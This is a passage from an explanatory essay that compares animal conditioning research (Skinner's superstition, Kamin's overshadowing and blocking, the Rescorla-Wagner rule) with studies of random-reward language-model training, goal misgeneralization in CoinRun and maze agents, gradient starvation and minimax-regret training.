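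This is adventitious reinforcement, but without the snowball effect that Skinner described. When the probability of choosing left is 90 per cent, left is rewarded nine times as often as right, but each reward for left moves the log-odds only a ninth as far as a reward for right. The two effects cancel, so any remaining drift is due to chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also analysed a learner with two actions, and found that a small random update makes the learner more one-sided on average if the likelier action has a probability below about 82 per cent, and less one-sided above that.

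A language model has far more actions, and an update made on one question also changes its answers to others. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that when a coin toss decides the rewards, the basic GRPO update still averages zero, while the spread of the updates depends on the model and the questions. They add that the software that applies the updates rescales them based on recent updates, so the average in a real training run may not be exactly zero.

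### Clipping, memorized answers and competence

Drift alone would improve performance in some runs and reduce it in others. Shao and colleagues reported consistent gains, so something else may have pushed the model in one direction.

Shao and colleagues' proposed explanation is clipping. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability above 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote the answers, or to lower it below 0.8 times. A token that starts at 85 per cent can never reach its upper limit, because that would be 102 per cent, but a token that starts at 2 per cent reaches its limit at 2.4 per cent. Clipping therefore limits chance increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, so the average update is no longer zero. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this would favour the model's habit of writing code. Shao and colleagues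 first offered this idea as a conjecture, then presented it as their explanation in a 2026 revision.

Without clipping, the use of code no longer rose reliably and accuracy did not improve on average, though some runs still reached high accuracy. Two of the three methods used to remove clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which makes those comparisons hard to interpret.

Chen and colleagues trained the same model with nearly the same settings and found the reverse. Their unclipped runs often improved, and some of their clipped runs declined. Clipping affected only about one token in a thousand, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. The correction could still matter, because the larger part has a random sign and tends to cancel over time, whereas a small push in a constant direction accumulates.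 Mao and colleagues provide better evidence from 55 runs in which no token ever left the clipping range. Of the 15 that used random reward and groups of four answers, five still gained more than ten points. None of the 15 with groups of eight did. So a model can improve without clipping, though clipping may have contributed to the original result.

Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites an experiment that gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, while a Llama model did so for 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and other uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

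If that is right, the gains should disappear on new problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports a test of this on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions from a competition for high-school students. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions, but most of that gain disappeared on the 2025 questions, which are newer than the model.

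Memorized answers probably account for a good part of the gain on MATH-500. They can't account for all gains from random reward, because Mao and colleagues obtained large gains on word problems they had generated themselves. Chen and colleagues found that random reward also improved a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. This is a weaker counterexample because, as they note, both the original Llama and the model it imitated show signs of having seen MATH-500.

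Chen and colleagues' own explanation is the model's starting competence. Suppose n of 16 answers are correct. Rewarding correct answers gives them a combined advantage, before GRPO rescales it, of

n × (16 − n) / 16

which is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A coin toss rewards some wrong answers and passes over some correct ones. Chen and colleagues call the advantage that the correct answers lose in this way "damage", and they show that a model which is usually right suffers less of it. They argue that such a model is therefore more likely to improve.

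This argument does not explain why random reward should make strong models more accurate. The average damage equals the entire combined advantage, whatever n is, so on average random reward leaves the correct answers with no advantage. A strong model loses less only because its correct answers had a smaller combined advantage to begin with. The calculation does explain why training is steadier for strong models, since the variance of the damage also shrinks as n rises above half.

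The experiments still suggest that the starting model matters. The Llama model trained by imitation improved, whereas Shao and colleagues reported that base Llama models got worse. When Chen and colleagues trained on harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved steadily at first. However, these models differ in many ways besides competence, and each learned from its own answers.

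### The same answers and coin tosses for two checkpoints

Mao and colleagues used two published checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, copies of the model saved at different points in its training, to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the answers. The first came from the end of pre-training, which used mostly web text. The second came 5 billion tokens later, early in mid-training, a stage that uses selected material, including school-style arithmetic problems.

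Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 generated word problems. Mao and colleagues tossed a coin to decide the reward for each answer, then trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. They repeated the procedure 16 times with new answers and new tosses, and tested the trained models on 200 other problems.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy at start | Mean gain, in points | Best run at end |
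|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

In each pair, the same wrong answers were rewarded and the same correct answers went unrewarded for both learners. The damage Chen and colleagues describe was the same for both, so the difference between them must come from the learners themselves.

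Individual runs varied widely around the mean gains. When the later checkpoint learned from the earlier one's answers, one run reached 80 per cent and two others about 44, but nine of the 16 ended below where they had started. Only one of Mao and colleagues' six planned tests gave a clear result after correction for multiple testing: with the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint changed more, up or down, by an average of 13.6 points compared with 1.75. The evidence that the later checkpoint is more changeable is stronger than the evidence that it improves more.

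The scoring also complicates the comparison. The earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then made up another, and the scoring program could take a number from the made-up one. Under a second scoring rule, which ignores everything from the invented question onward, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5 per cent and the later one at 14.5. Training then lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to 28.8 or 21.2 per cent, depending on whose answers it learned from, and raised the later one's to 38.4 or 39.3. So random reward did affect the earlier checkpoint, but it mostly lowered the scores.

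The runs varied just as much when the model learned from its own answers in the usual way. Eight runs from the later checkpoint, which again started at 13.5 per cent, ended at 2.5, 5, 16, 17.5, 59, 67.5, 77 and 77.5. Four runs that rewarded correct answers all ended at 98.5 per cent or above. Mao and colleagues tested twelve checkpoints from mid-training, and this one was the most favourable. At the least favourable, random reward lowered the model's score by 11.8 points on average. Across all twelve checkpoints, 15 of 96 runs ended at 50 per cent or more under lenient marking, but none of the 15 did when answers had to be in the requested format to count.

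Mao and colleagues then trained the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5 per cent, with every question replaced by random tokens. They kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the labels around the question in one condition, and randomized the whole prompt in the other. Each condition had 32 runs, and all the tests used real problems.

With the instruction, the runs ended between 0 and 68.5 per cent. Four gained more than ten points, 12 lost more than ten, and the average fell to 17.5 per cent. Without it, every run ended between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The instruction therefore widened the spread of outcomes without raising the average. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar. Its eight runs with the instruction ended between 0 and 91.5 per cent, and its eight runs without it ended between 43 and 51 per cent. The two conditions also drew their random tokens from somewhat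 different lists, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

### Which pigeon prediction fits better

If Staddon and Simmelhag's account carried over to these models, Mao and colleagues' runs should have converged, but they did not. The same checkpoint ended near zero in some runs and near 80 per cent in others. Skinner's account predicts this spread, but the two-action learner also produces one without any snowball effect. The spread therefore shows that accidental rewards change behaviour, but not that the resulting habits reinforce themselves.

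Almost all the other evidence favours Staddon and Simmelhag. The same answers and rewards had different effects on two checkpoints of one model. Removing the mathematics instruction nearly stopped the model's scores from changing, much as moving the hopper changed what pigeons did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to rely on writing code, which it already did in two thirds of its answers, while models that never wrote code before training did not start. A model's prior disposition is therefore the better predictor of whether it will change and what it will do more of. Chance strongly affects how much a model changes in a particular run, and sometimes whether it ends up better or worse.

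This verdict is provisional because the studies mainly measured accuracy. Models from two runs with the same score may have acquired different habits, and a fall in accuracy could reflect a new habit or just damage to the model. Writing code is also a method of solving problems rather than a goal, and none of these experiments tested whether a model had acquired a new goal that it would pursue in other situations. Such a goal would not count as goal misgeneralization, because the reward in training was random.

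In *Superstition in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues trained a deep reinforcement-learning agent on four video games designed to mislead players, and described some of its behaviour as superstitious. Such behaviour in one agent is weak evidence for adventitious reinforcement. Points in those games depend on what the agent does, so an odd habit may be left over from a reward that the agent earned. We also can't tell from one agent's habit whether a second agent, trained from the same starting point with different random numbers, would have developed the same habit.

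## Overshadowing: agents that run past the coin or follow a colour

The agent that ran past the coin in the video game CoinRun had been rewarded in training for touching it. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent could have learned about the coin, the far right or both. Rats face much the same situation when a light and a noise come on together before a shock, and they often learn a lot about one and very little about the other.

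### Strong and weak cues in animals

Ivan Pavlov reported many times that when a strong and a weak stimulus were trained together, the strong one overshadowed the weak one. In a 1967 talk, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin described a clear case in rats. The rats pressed a bar for food. Four times a day, a signal came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. A rat that had learned to fear the signal stopped pressing while the signal was on.

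For one group, the signal was a light together with a quiet noise of 50 decibels. After eight of these trials, Kamin played the noise alone, and the rats kept pressing almost as usual. They had to learn about the noise from scratch. Rats trained on the same noise alone came to fear it, so it was loud enough to learn about. When Kamin paired the light with a noise of 60 or 80 decibels instead, the rats feared the noise on its own.

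Kamin attributed this to how quickly rats learned about each signal. Rats trained on the light alone had finished learning by the fifth trial, before rats trained on the quiet noise showed much fear. He suggested that rats given both finished learning about the light before they could start on the noise, and then had nothing more to learn from the shock. If so, overshadowing and blocking have the same cause.

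Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the animal learns about both cues at once. Suppose the strong cue has a salience of 0.3 and the weak one 0.1, with β = 0.5 and λ = 100:

| Trial | Shared prediction error | Strong cue gains | Weak cue gains | Strengths afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15 | 5 | 15 and 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 12 | 4 | 27 and 9 |
| 3 | 64 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 36.6 and 12.2 |
| Many | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 and 25 |

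The strong cue gains three times as much on every trial, so it ends with three quarters of the total strength and the weak cue with one quarter. In general,

V_weak = λ × α_weak / (α_weak + α_strong)

Trained alone, either cue would eventually reach 100. The weak cue would just take longer.

The table also shows that overshadowing should build up over trials, because the weak cue gains 5 on the first trial whether or not the strong cue is present. After ten trials, the weak cue has a strength of 22 when trained with the strong cue and 40 when trained alone. After fifty trials, the strengths are 25 and 92.

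Animals do not always follow this rule. Some experimenters have found overshadowing after a single trial, and others have found that it shrinks with long training, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts. Some cues even strengthen learning about each other. Rats that fall ill after smelling an odour and tasting a flavour together can learn to avoid the odour more strongly than rats that fall ill after only smelling it. Earlier training can also change a cue's salience. Blaisdell, Denniston and colleagues (2000) paired a weak cue with a strong saccharin solution before using it in overshadowing training with shock, and the rats later feared the cue more than rats without that history did.

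### CoinRun, the mazes, and keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts future reward. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. They trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so they could not succeed by memorizing a few routes.

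In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only way to earn points is to touch the coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still got through the levels skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin and carried on to the end.

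To call this overshadowing, we need evidence that the agents could have learned about the coin if its position had not been predictable. In other training runs, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the levels, and far fewer agents ran past it in the test. More randomization reduced the number further. The coin was therefore easy enough to see and learn about.

It is less clear whether the original agents had learned anything about the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than this. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward over 1,000 episodes whether or not the coin was visible. The coin therefore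 had at most a small influence on what the agents did.

The critic is the part of the agent most like an animal learning what predicts food, because it learns to predict reward. Langosco and colleagues showed it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. It predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the coin should have kept some of the associative strength unless its salience was close to zero.

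They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward. The agent is therefore hard to describe with a single set of associative strengths, because its two parts learned different correlates of reward from the same training.

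In the maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.

In another version, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line instead of the cheese. The line was placed at random, so no position was better than another. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent could match the old goal by shape or by colour. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Neither choice is wrong in itself, and going for the gem counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

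In the last game, keys and chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent often collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

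Keys and chests is less like overshadowing than the other games. A coin and the far right of a level are both present when the reward arrives, but the agent picks up a key earlier, as a necessary step towards the reward. The agent behaves more like the pigeons that kept pecking a key that lit up before food came. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happens more often than the reward.

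Shah and colleagues describe a failure that no one had deliberately set up. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe its recent rewards. In training it sometimes had a partner that knew the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. The researchers then gave it a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following despite repeated penalties and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

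The partner may have been unusually salient. The agent was also trained to predict the partner's position relative to itself, which must have helped the network represent the partner well. The agent's input also included the penalties, but the agent had little need to use them while it followed a reliable partner. Training the agent without the prediction task would show whether the task made it more likely to follow a bad partner.

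### Colour, shape and the random seed

An agent receives colour directly, as numbers for each pixel, but has to learn to recognize a shape. This difference is too simple an explanation for the agents' preference for yellow gems, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found when they trained more than 1,000 agents to test it in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

The game shrinks each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent sees it. This makes the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. Part of the preference Langosco and colleagues measured may therefore have come from agents that could not see the line.

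Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects in pure colours so that they stayed visible. They also shrank the maze to five by five squares and removed the dead ends, which cut the time to train an agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on. They tested each agent 1,000 times. Since an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, choosing an object in 80 per cent of tests counts as a full preference.

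When agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many preferred the line, but others preferred the gem. Changing only the random seed could reverse an agent's preference.

The reason is probably how computers store colours. An image is stored as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line with the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that relies on the red grid will find the yellow gem but not the green line, while one that relies on the green grid can find either.

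To test this explanation, they trained another 100 agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that preferred the green line should also have preferred a yellow gem to a red line, because the gem appears in the green grid and the red line does not. They tended to do so, and one preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the other.

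Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit, and shape probably explains some of the remaining mismatch. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so that grid alone can't explain why many agents chose the line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests a preference for lines combined with a weaker preference for green. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently.

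Salience explains which cue the agents followed only if someone has measured the salience of each cue separately. Langosco and colleagues saw that the agents learned to move right and inferred that moving right was easier to learn. This may well be true, but it describes the result without explaining it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek came closer to identifying a cause, since they used one set of choices to predict another. But they worked out after training which colour grid an agent was using, and their explanation does not rest on any measure of how quickly agents learn from each grid alone.

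Salience would have to be measured separately for each agent. On a black background, the red and green grids contain the same picture of a yellow line, so on average they should be about equally salient. The Rescorla-Wagner rule would then give each grid half the associative strength in every agent. Some agents fit this, but others relied heavily on one grid, presumably because of their initial weights or the mazes they were trained on. An experimenter can deal with this variation better in a network than in a rat, because the same network can be trained three times from the same initial weights, with only the red grid, with only the green, and with both.

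The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that agents learn the simplest goal that works in training. "Go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end", so it should constrain fewer of the network's parameters, and training should be more likely to find it. The post presents this as a guess and reports no experiments. The explanation also has the same weakness as salience if people judge simplicity after seeing what the agent did. One commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

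### Gradient starvation

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where features a network learns early prevent it from learning others that are just as informative. They brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a network to tell the two apart. It classified new photographs perfectly if they had been altered in the same way. On unaltered photographs it was right 43.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The network had not learned to use the animals' whiskers and outlines, although these were visible in the training photographs.

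The mechanism is easiest to see in a network with a single layer. Networks that sort things into classes usually train on a measure of error called cross-entropy. For a picture of a dog, the weight that connects feature j to the answer "dog" then changes by

Δw_j = η × x_j × (1 − p)

where η is the step size, x_j is how strongly the feature is present in the picture, and p is the probability the network already gives to "dog". All the features in the picture share the factor 1 − p, just as all the cues on a trial share one prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. At the start p is 0.5. Once brightness alone has raised p to 0.99, the factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, and the whiskers receive a fiftieth of the push they would have received at the beginning. This is very close to Kamin's explanation of why his rats did not learn about the quiet noise.

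*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved a more exact result for a simplified, very wide network with two features that occur in overlapping sets of examples. Strengthening the stronger feature makes the trained network respond less to the weaker one. In the Rescorla-Wagner formula, V_weak likewise falls as α_strong rises, because α_strong appears only in the denominator.

The Rescorla-Wagner error, however, reaches zero once the cues together fully predict the outcome, and the weak cue then stops gaining strength. The factor 1 − p only approaches zero, so the weak feature keeps gaining, ever more slowly, for as long as training lasts. Some of the overshadowing might therefore wear off with enough training, as it does in some animal experiments, though probably for different reasons.

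A network can also learn a feature too weakly because the feature is rare. Tachet des Combes and colleagues consider a feature that occurs only in pictures of dogs, but in just one in ten of them, alongside another that occurs in all of them. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if training stops when the network is 99.99 per cent confident about every dog, it will be at most 72 per cent confident that a picture containing only the rare feature shows a dog.

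These results are about learning from labels, whereas the CoinRun agent learned from reward, but something similar should happen there for two reasons. An agent that already runs right 99 times in 100 changes little after another successful run, like the two-action learner under random reward. And once the critic predicts the reward at the end of the level, reward minus baseline is close to zero. An agent that had learned to run right would therefore learn little about the coin. Langosco and colleagues did not track these updates during training, so gradient starvation is a plausible but unobserved cause of their agents' behaviour.

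*Gradient Starvation* also proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalizes the network for large outputs. This keeps the network from becoming very confident based on one feature, so some error remains to drive learning of the others. In one experiment, networks had to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images. Colour matched the correct label in 80 to 90 per cent of training images but in only 10 per cent of test images. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training and 68.4 per cent with spectral decoupling.

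The digit experiment is not a pure case of overshadowing, because colour was the better guide in training. A quarter of the labels were wrong on purpose, so the shape of a digit could predict the label at most 75 per cent of the time. The researchers also tuned every method with access to the test conditions, which makes the result look better than it should. The network trained with the remedy still learned about colour, and did just as badly as the ordinary one when shown colour without a digit. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when a digit was present.

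Spectral decoupling also helped a network classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where very few of the blond people were men. A standard network did worst on blond men, classifying 40 per cent of them correctly. Spectral decoupling raised this to 83 per cent, but average accuracy across all groups fell by three percentage points.

### Breaking the link between the two cues

A simpler remedy is to train with cues that don't always occur together. In 1968 Allan Wagner and colleagues tested how animals respond to such training. They always presented a light with one of two tones, and an outcome such as food followed half the time. For some animals, the outcome always followed one tone and never followed the other. For the rest, it followed each tone half the time. The light was equally reliable for all the animals, but those with informative tones responded to the light much less.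 Psychologists call this relative validity, because what an animal learns about a cue depends on how well that cue predicts the outcome compared with other cues.

The result helped to inspire the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but the rule explains it only with the extra assumption that animals learn faster from the outcome than from its absence. If they learn equally fast from both, and the light and tones are equally salient, the light ends with a third of the maximum strength in both groups. If they learn twice as fast from the outcome, the light ends at 44 per cent of the maximum with the uninformative tones and 33 per cent with the informative ones. The delta rule for neural networks uses the same learning rate whether or not the outcome occurs, so it would not reproduce what the animals did.

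Placing the CoinRun coin at random in some levels makes the far right a partly valid cue in the same way. If 2 per cent of coins are moved, the far right is still correct in about 98 per cent of levels, while the coin is correct in all of them. The Rescorla-Wagner rule therefore predicts that the coin will eventually gain all the associative strength, however few levels have a moved coin. Having fewer of these levels should only slow the process.

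The CoinRun results fit that prediction quite well. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to pursue coins anywhere. The maze agents needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved, but the agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

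In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built their own mazes and measured how many "distinguishing" levels are needed, meaning levels in which an agent that pursues the reward correlate can do badly. When the cheese was usually in a corner, agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn levels went to the corner unless about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent of distinguishing levels was enough to teach the agents to go for the cheese. Training for much longer on the dish mazes made the agents only slightly more robust, so a shortage of distinguishing levels seems to do more than slow learning.

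One likely reason is that an agent's behaviour determines what it experiences. Wagner's design gives an animal the tone and the outcome on schedule, and it can learn from both. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner may never touch cheese placed elsewhere, so it never receives the reward that would correct it. A CoinRun agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident, which may be why 2 per cent of levels was enough in that game.

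Abdel Sadek and colleagues solve this by choosing levels according to the agent's regret, which is the highest possible return in a level minus the agent's return. Suppose cheese is worth 1 and the agent always goes to the corner. Its regret is 0 if the cheese is in the corner and close to 1 if the cheese is somewhere else. If the cheese is somewhere else in 1 per cent of levels, the average regret in ordinary training is only about 0.01. An adversary that looks for levels with high regret will keep picking those levels, so the agent has to learn to find the cheese.

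They prove two results, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. First, if training stops once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible, an agent that pursues only the correlate can pass when the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε. Second, if training instead minimizes the agent's worst-case regret and comes within ε of the minimum, the agent's return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels, even one made up entirely of distinguishing levels.

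Regret can remain high when prediction error is zero. If a critic has learned to predict no reward when the cheese is away from the corner, it makes no error when the agent gets none, so it would learn nothing more. Nor would an animal that follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The regret is still 1, because a better agent would have found the cheese. Minimax-regret training can therefore keep correcting the agent's mistake even after the critic has learned to predict the missing reward.

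Regret is hard to calculate in practice without knowing the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an estimate based on the highest return the agent had earned in a level, and compared it with the exact value from a program that solves each maze. They also compared two adversaries. One stores and replays high-regret levels, and the other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to them.

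When 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, all the combinations worked in the corner maze, while ordinary training failed. With exact regret, ACCEL worked well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. With estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. An agent rarely earns a high return by luck in a level with many keys and few chests, so its highest recorded return was low and its estimated regret was small. The adversary therefore did not select the levels the agent most needed to train on.

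If training included no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could still succeed as long as its random changes could create some. The reward must also be correct in the levels the adversary finds. Designers can arrange both conditions in a maze, but this is harder when they do not know which correlate of the reward an agent might pursue, or when their reward is least reliable in rare situations.

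## Blocking: rats that ignore a second warning signal

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes saw both cues from the start of training. Training can also happen in stages, with a new cue added to one the learner already relies on. Leon Kamin discovered blocking by training rats this way, and the finding did much to persuade psychologists that animals learn when an outcome surprises them, not simply when two events occur together. Blocking has proved harder to reproduce than its prominence in textbooks suggests.

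### Kamin's noise and light

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, used the same procedure as in his work on overshadowing. He measured the rats' fear of a signal by how far it suppressed their pressing of a bar for food:

suppression ratio = presses during the signal / (presses during the signal + presses in the three minutes before it)

A rat that presses 100 times before the signal and 100 times during it has a ratio of 0.5, which means no fear. If it presses only five times during the signal, the ratio is about 0.05, which means strong fear.

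The signals were an 80-decibel noise and a ceiling light in an otherwise dark box. At the end, Kamin tested each rat with the light alone. The table gives the median ratio for each group.

| First training | Second training | Ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|
| 16 trials of noise | 8 trials of noise and light | 0.45 |
| None | 8 trials of noise and light | 0.05 |
| 8 trials of noise and light | 16 trials of noise | 0.25 |
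| 24 trials of noise | None | 0.44 |

Rats that had first learned to fear the noise showed almost no fear of the light. Their ratio was nearly the same as that of rats that had never seen the light before the test. Rats with no earlier noise training feared the light strongly after the same eight trials with it. The third group had the same trials as the first group in the opposite order. These rats feared the light more than the first group did, although four days had passed since they last saw it. When Kamin swapped the two signals, earlier training with the light blocked learning about the noise.

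More training with both signals did not reduce blocking. Kamin gave one group 24 trials of noise and light instead of eight, and its ratio was still 0.45. Blocking increased with the number of earlier noise trials. The ratio was 0.05 with no noise trials, 0.26 with four and 0.45 with 16. Kamin prevented blocking by playing the noise without shock, before he added the light, until the rats had nearly stopped fearing it. Doing this afterwards did not make the rats fear the light.

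Kamin soon had to abandon his first explanation, that the noise held the rats' attention so firmly that they did not notice the light. Of 153 rats trained on the noise, 106 pressed relatively more on the first trial with the light than on the trial before it, and only 17 pressed less. The change came before the shock on that trial, so the rats must have noticed the light. When Kamin added the light and left out the shock, the rats' ratio rose to 0.31 by the second such trial, whereas rats that heard the noise alone without shock were still at 0.02. Blocked rats could therefore see the light and learn from it, but they failed to learn about it when it added no new information.

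Kamin proposed that an animal connects a signal with a shock only if the shock surprises it. He tested this by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he introduced the light. The rats learned to fear the light, with a ratio of 0.14, an effect psychologists call unblocking. Rats that received 4 milliamperes throughout had a ratio of 0.36, which did not differ reliably from ordinary blocking, so the stronger shock was not enough by itself.

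### The calculation for the two groups

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, surprise is the shared prediction error. Suppose the noise and the light are equally salient, each cue gains 0.2 times the error on every trial, and λ, the strength the shock can support, is 100. After 16 trials of noise alone, the noise has a strength of

100 × (1 − 0.8¹⁶) = 97.2

and the error has shrunk to 2.8. The rats without noise training start the trials with both signals at an error of 100.

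| Trial with both signals | Error, no earlier training | Light gains | Error, noise trained first | Light gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 60 | 12 | 1.7 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 36 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Strength of the light after 8 trials | | 49.2 | | 1.4 |

The light gains the same fraction of the error in both groups, but noise training leaves hardly any error. More trials with both signals would change little because the remaining error soon disappears, which fits the result from Kamin's group with 24 trials. With only four noise trials, the light would end at about 20, between the other two values, and Kamin also found an intermediate result.

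The same calculation also produces unblocking. If the stronger shock raises λ to 150, the prediction error for the pretrained rats is 52.8 when the light first appears, and the light's associative strength ends at about 26. Associative strengths are not suppression ratios, and the learning rate and the new λ are invented for the example, so the calculation explains the order of Kamin's groups but not the size of the differences between them.

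### Missing surprise or learned inattention

Mackintosh's theory instead explains blocking through attention, which depends on how well a cue predicts the outcome. The light predicts the shock less well than the noise does, so the rat learns to ignore the light, which then gains little strength.

Mackintosh specified only the direction in which attention changes. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026), a program that simulates theories of conditioning, uses a later version of his theory with equations. In that version, attention to a cue falls if its error is larger than that of the other cues. If λ is 1, the error is 0.03 for the trained noise and 1 for the new light, which has no strength yet. If attention changes by 0.2 times the difference, attention to the light falls by about 0.19 on the first trial. In rats without noise training, the two errors are equal, so attention does not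 change.

The two theories disagree about the first trial with both signals. Mackintosh's original theory gives each cue its own error, and the rat has not yet learned that the light is redundant, so it should learn as much about the light on that trial as an untrained rat would. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, it should learn almost nothing about the light. This test does not work for the version of Mackintosh's theory with equations, because that version also multiplies learning by the error the cues share.

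A better test measures how quickly the rats learn about the light later, when it predicts something new. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the light a fixed salience, so under that rule blocking should not slow this later learning. If the rats have learned to ignore the light, they should learn more slowly. The comparison rats would need to have seen the light equally often, because familiarity alone can also slow learning about a cue.

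Kamin's data come close to both tests. After blocking, Kamin paired the light alone with shock for four trials and took the median ratio over all four. It was 0.28 for rats that had seen the light with the noise eight times and 0.38 for rats that had never seen it, so the blocked rats had learned a little about the light. But the ratio was also 0.28 for rats that had seen the light with the noise once and then had seven more trials of noise alone, so all the detectable learning had taken place on the first trial that combined the light and the noise.

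This seems to support Mackintosh. Kamin thought it was at least consistent with rats shutting out the light once it had proved redundant. He also offered an explanation that fits the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The rats pressed a little more when the light was added, so they may have been less certain of the shock and slightly surprised when it came. The second test is less favorable to Mackintosh. On his account, rats with seven extra chances to learn to ignore the light should have been slower to learn about it afterwards, but they were not. However, with four trials and between 8 and 20 rats in a group, the test could easily have missed a modest loss of attention.

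Another of Kamin's results is hard to explain with the Rescorla-Wagner rule. When he gave rats an unexpected second shock five seconds after the usual one on the trials with both signals, they learned about the light. A stronger shock sped up learning, but a second shock given from the beginning of training did not, so two shocks do not seem to act like one stronger shock. Kamin suggested that the surprise either made the rats look back over what had just happened or made them more alert on later trials, but he could not yet tell which.

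The theories make different predictions about what happens when training changes again. If blocking occurs only because there is no prediction error, a learner can learn the blocked cue as soon as the old cue stops predicting the outcome. If the learner has come to ignore the blocked cue, it will be slow to learn it even then.

### Fifteen failures to find blocking

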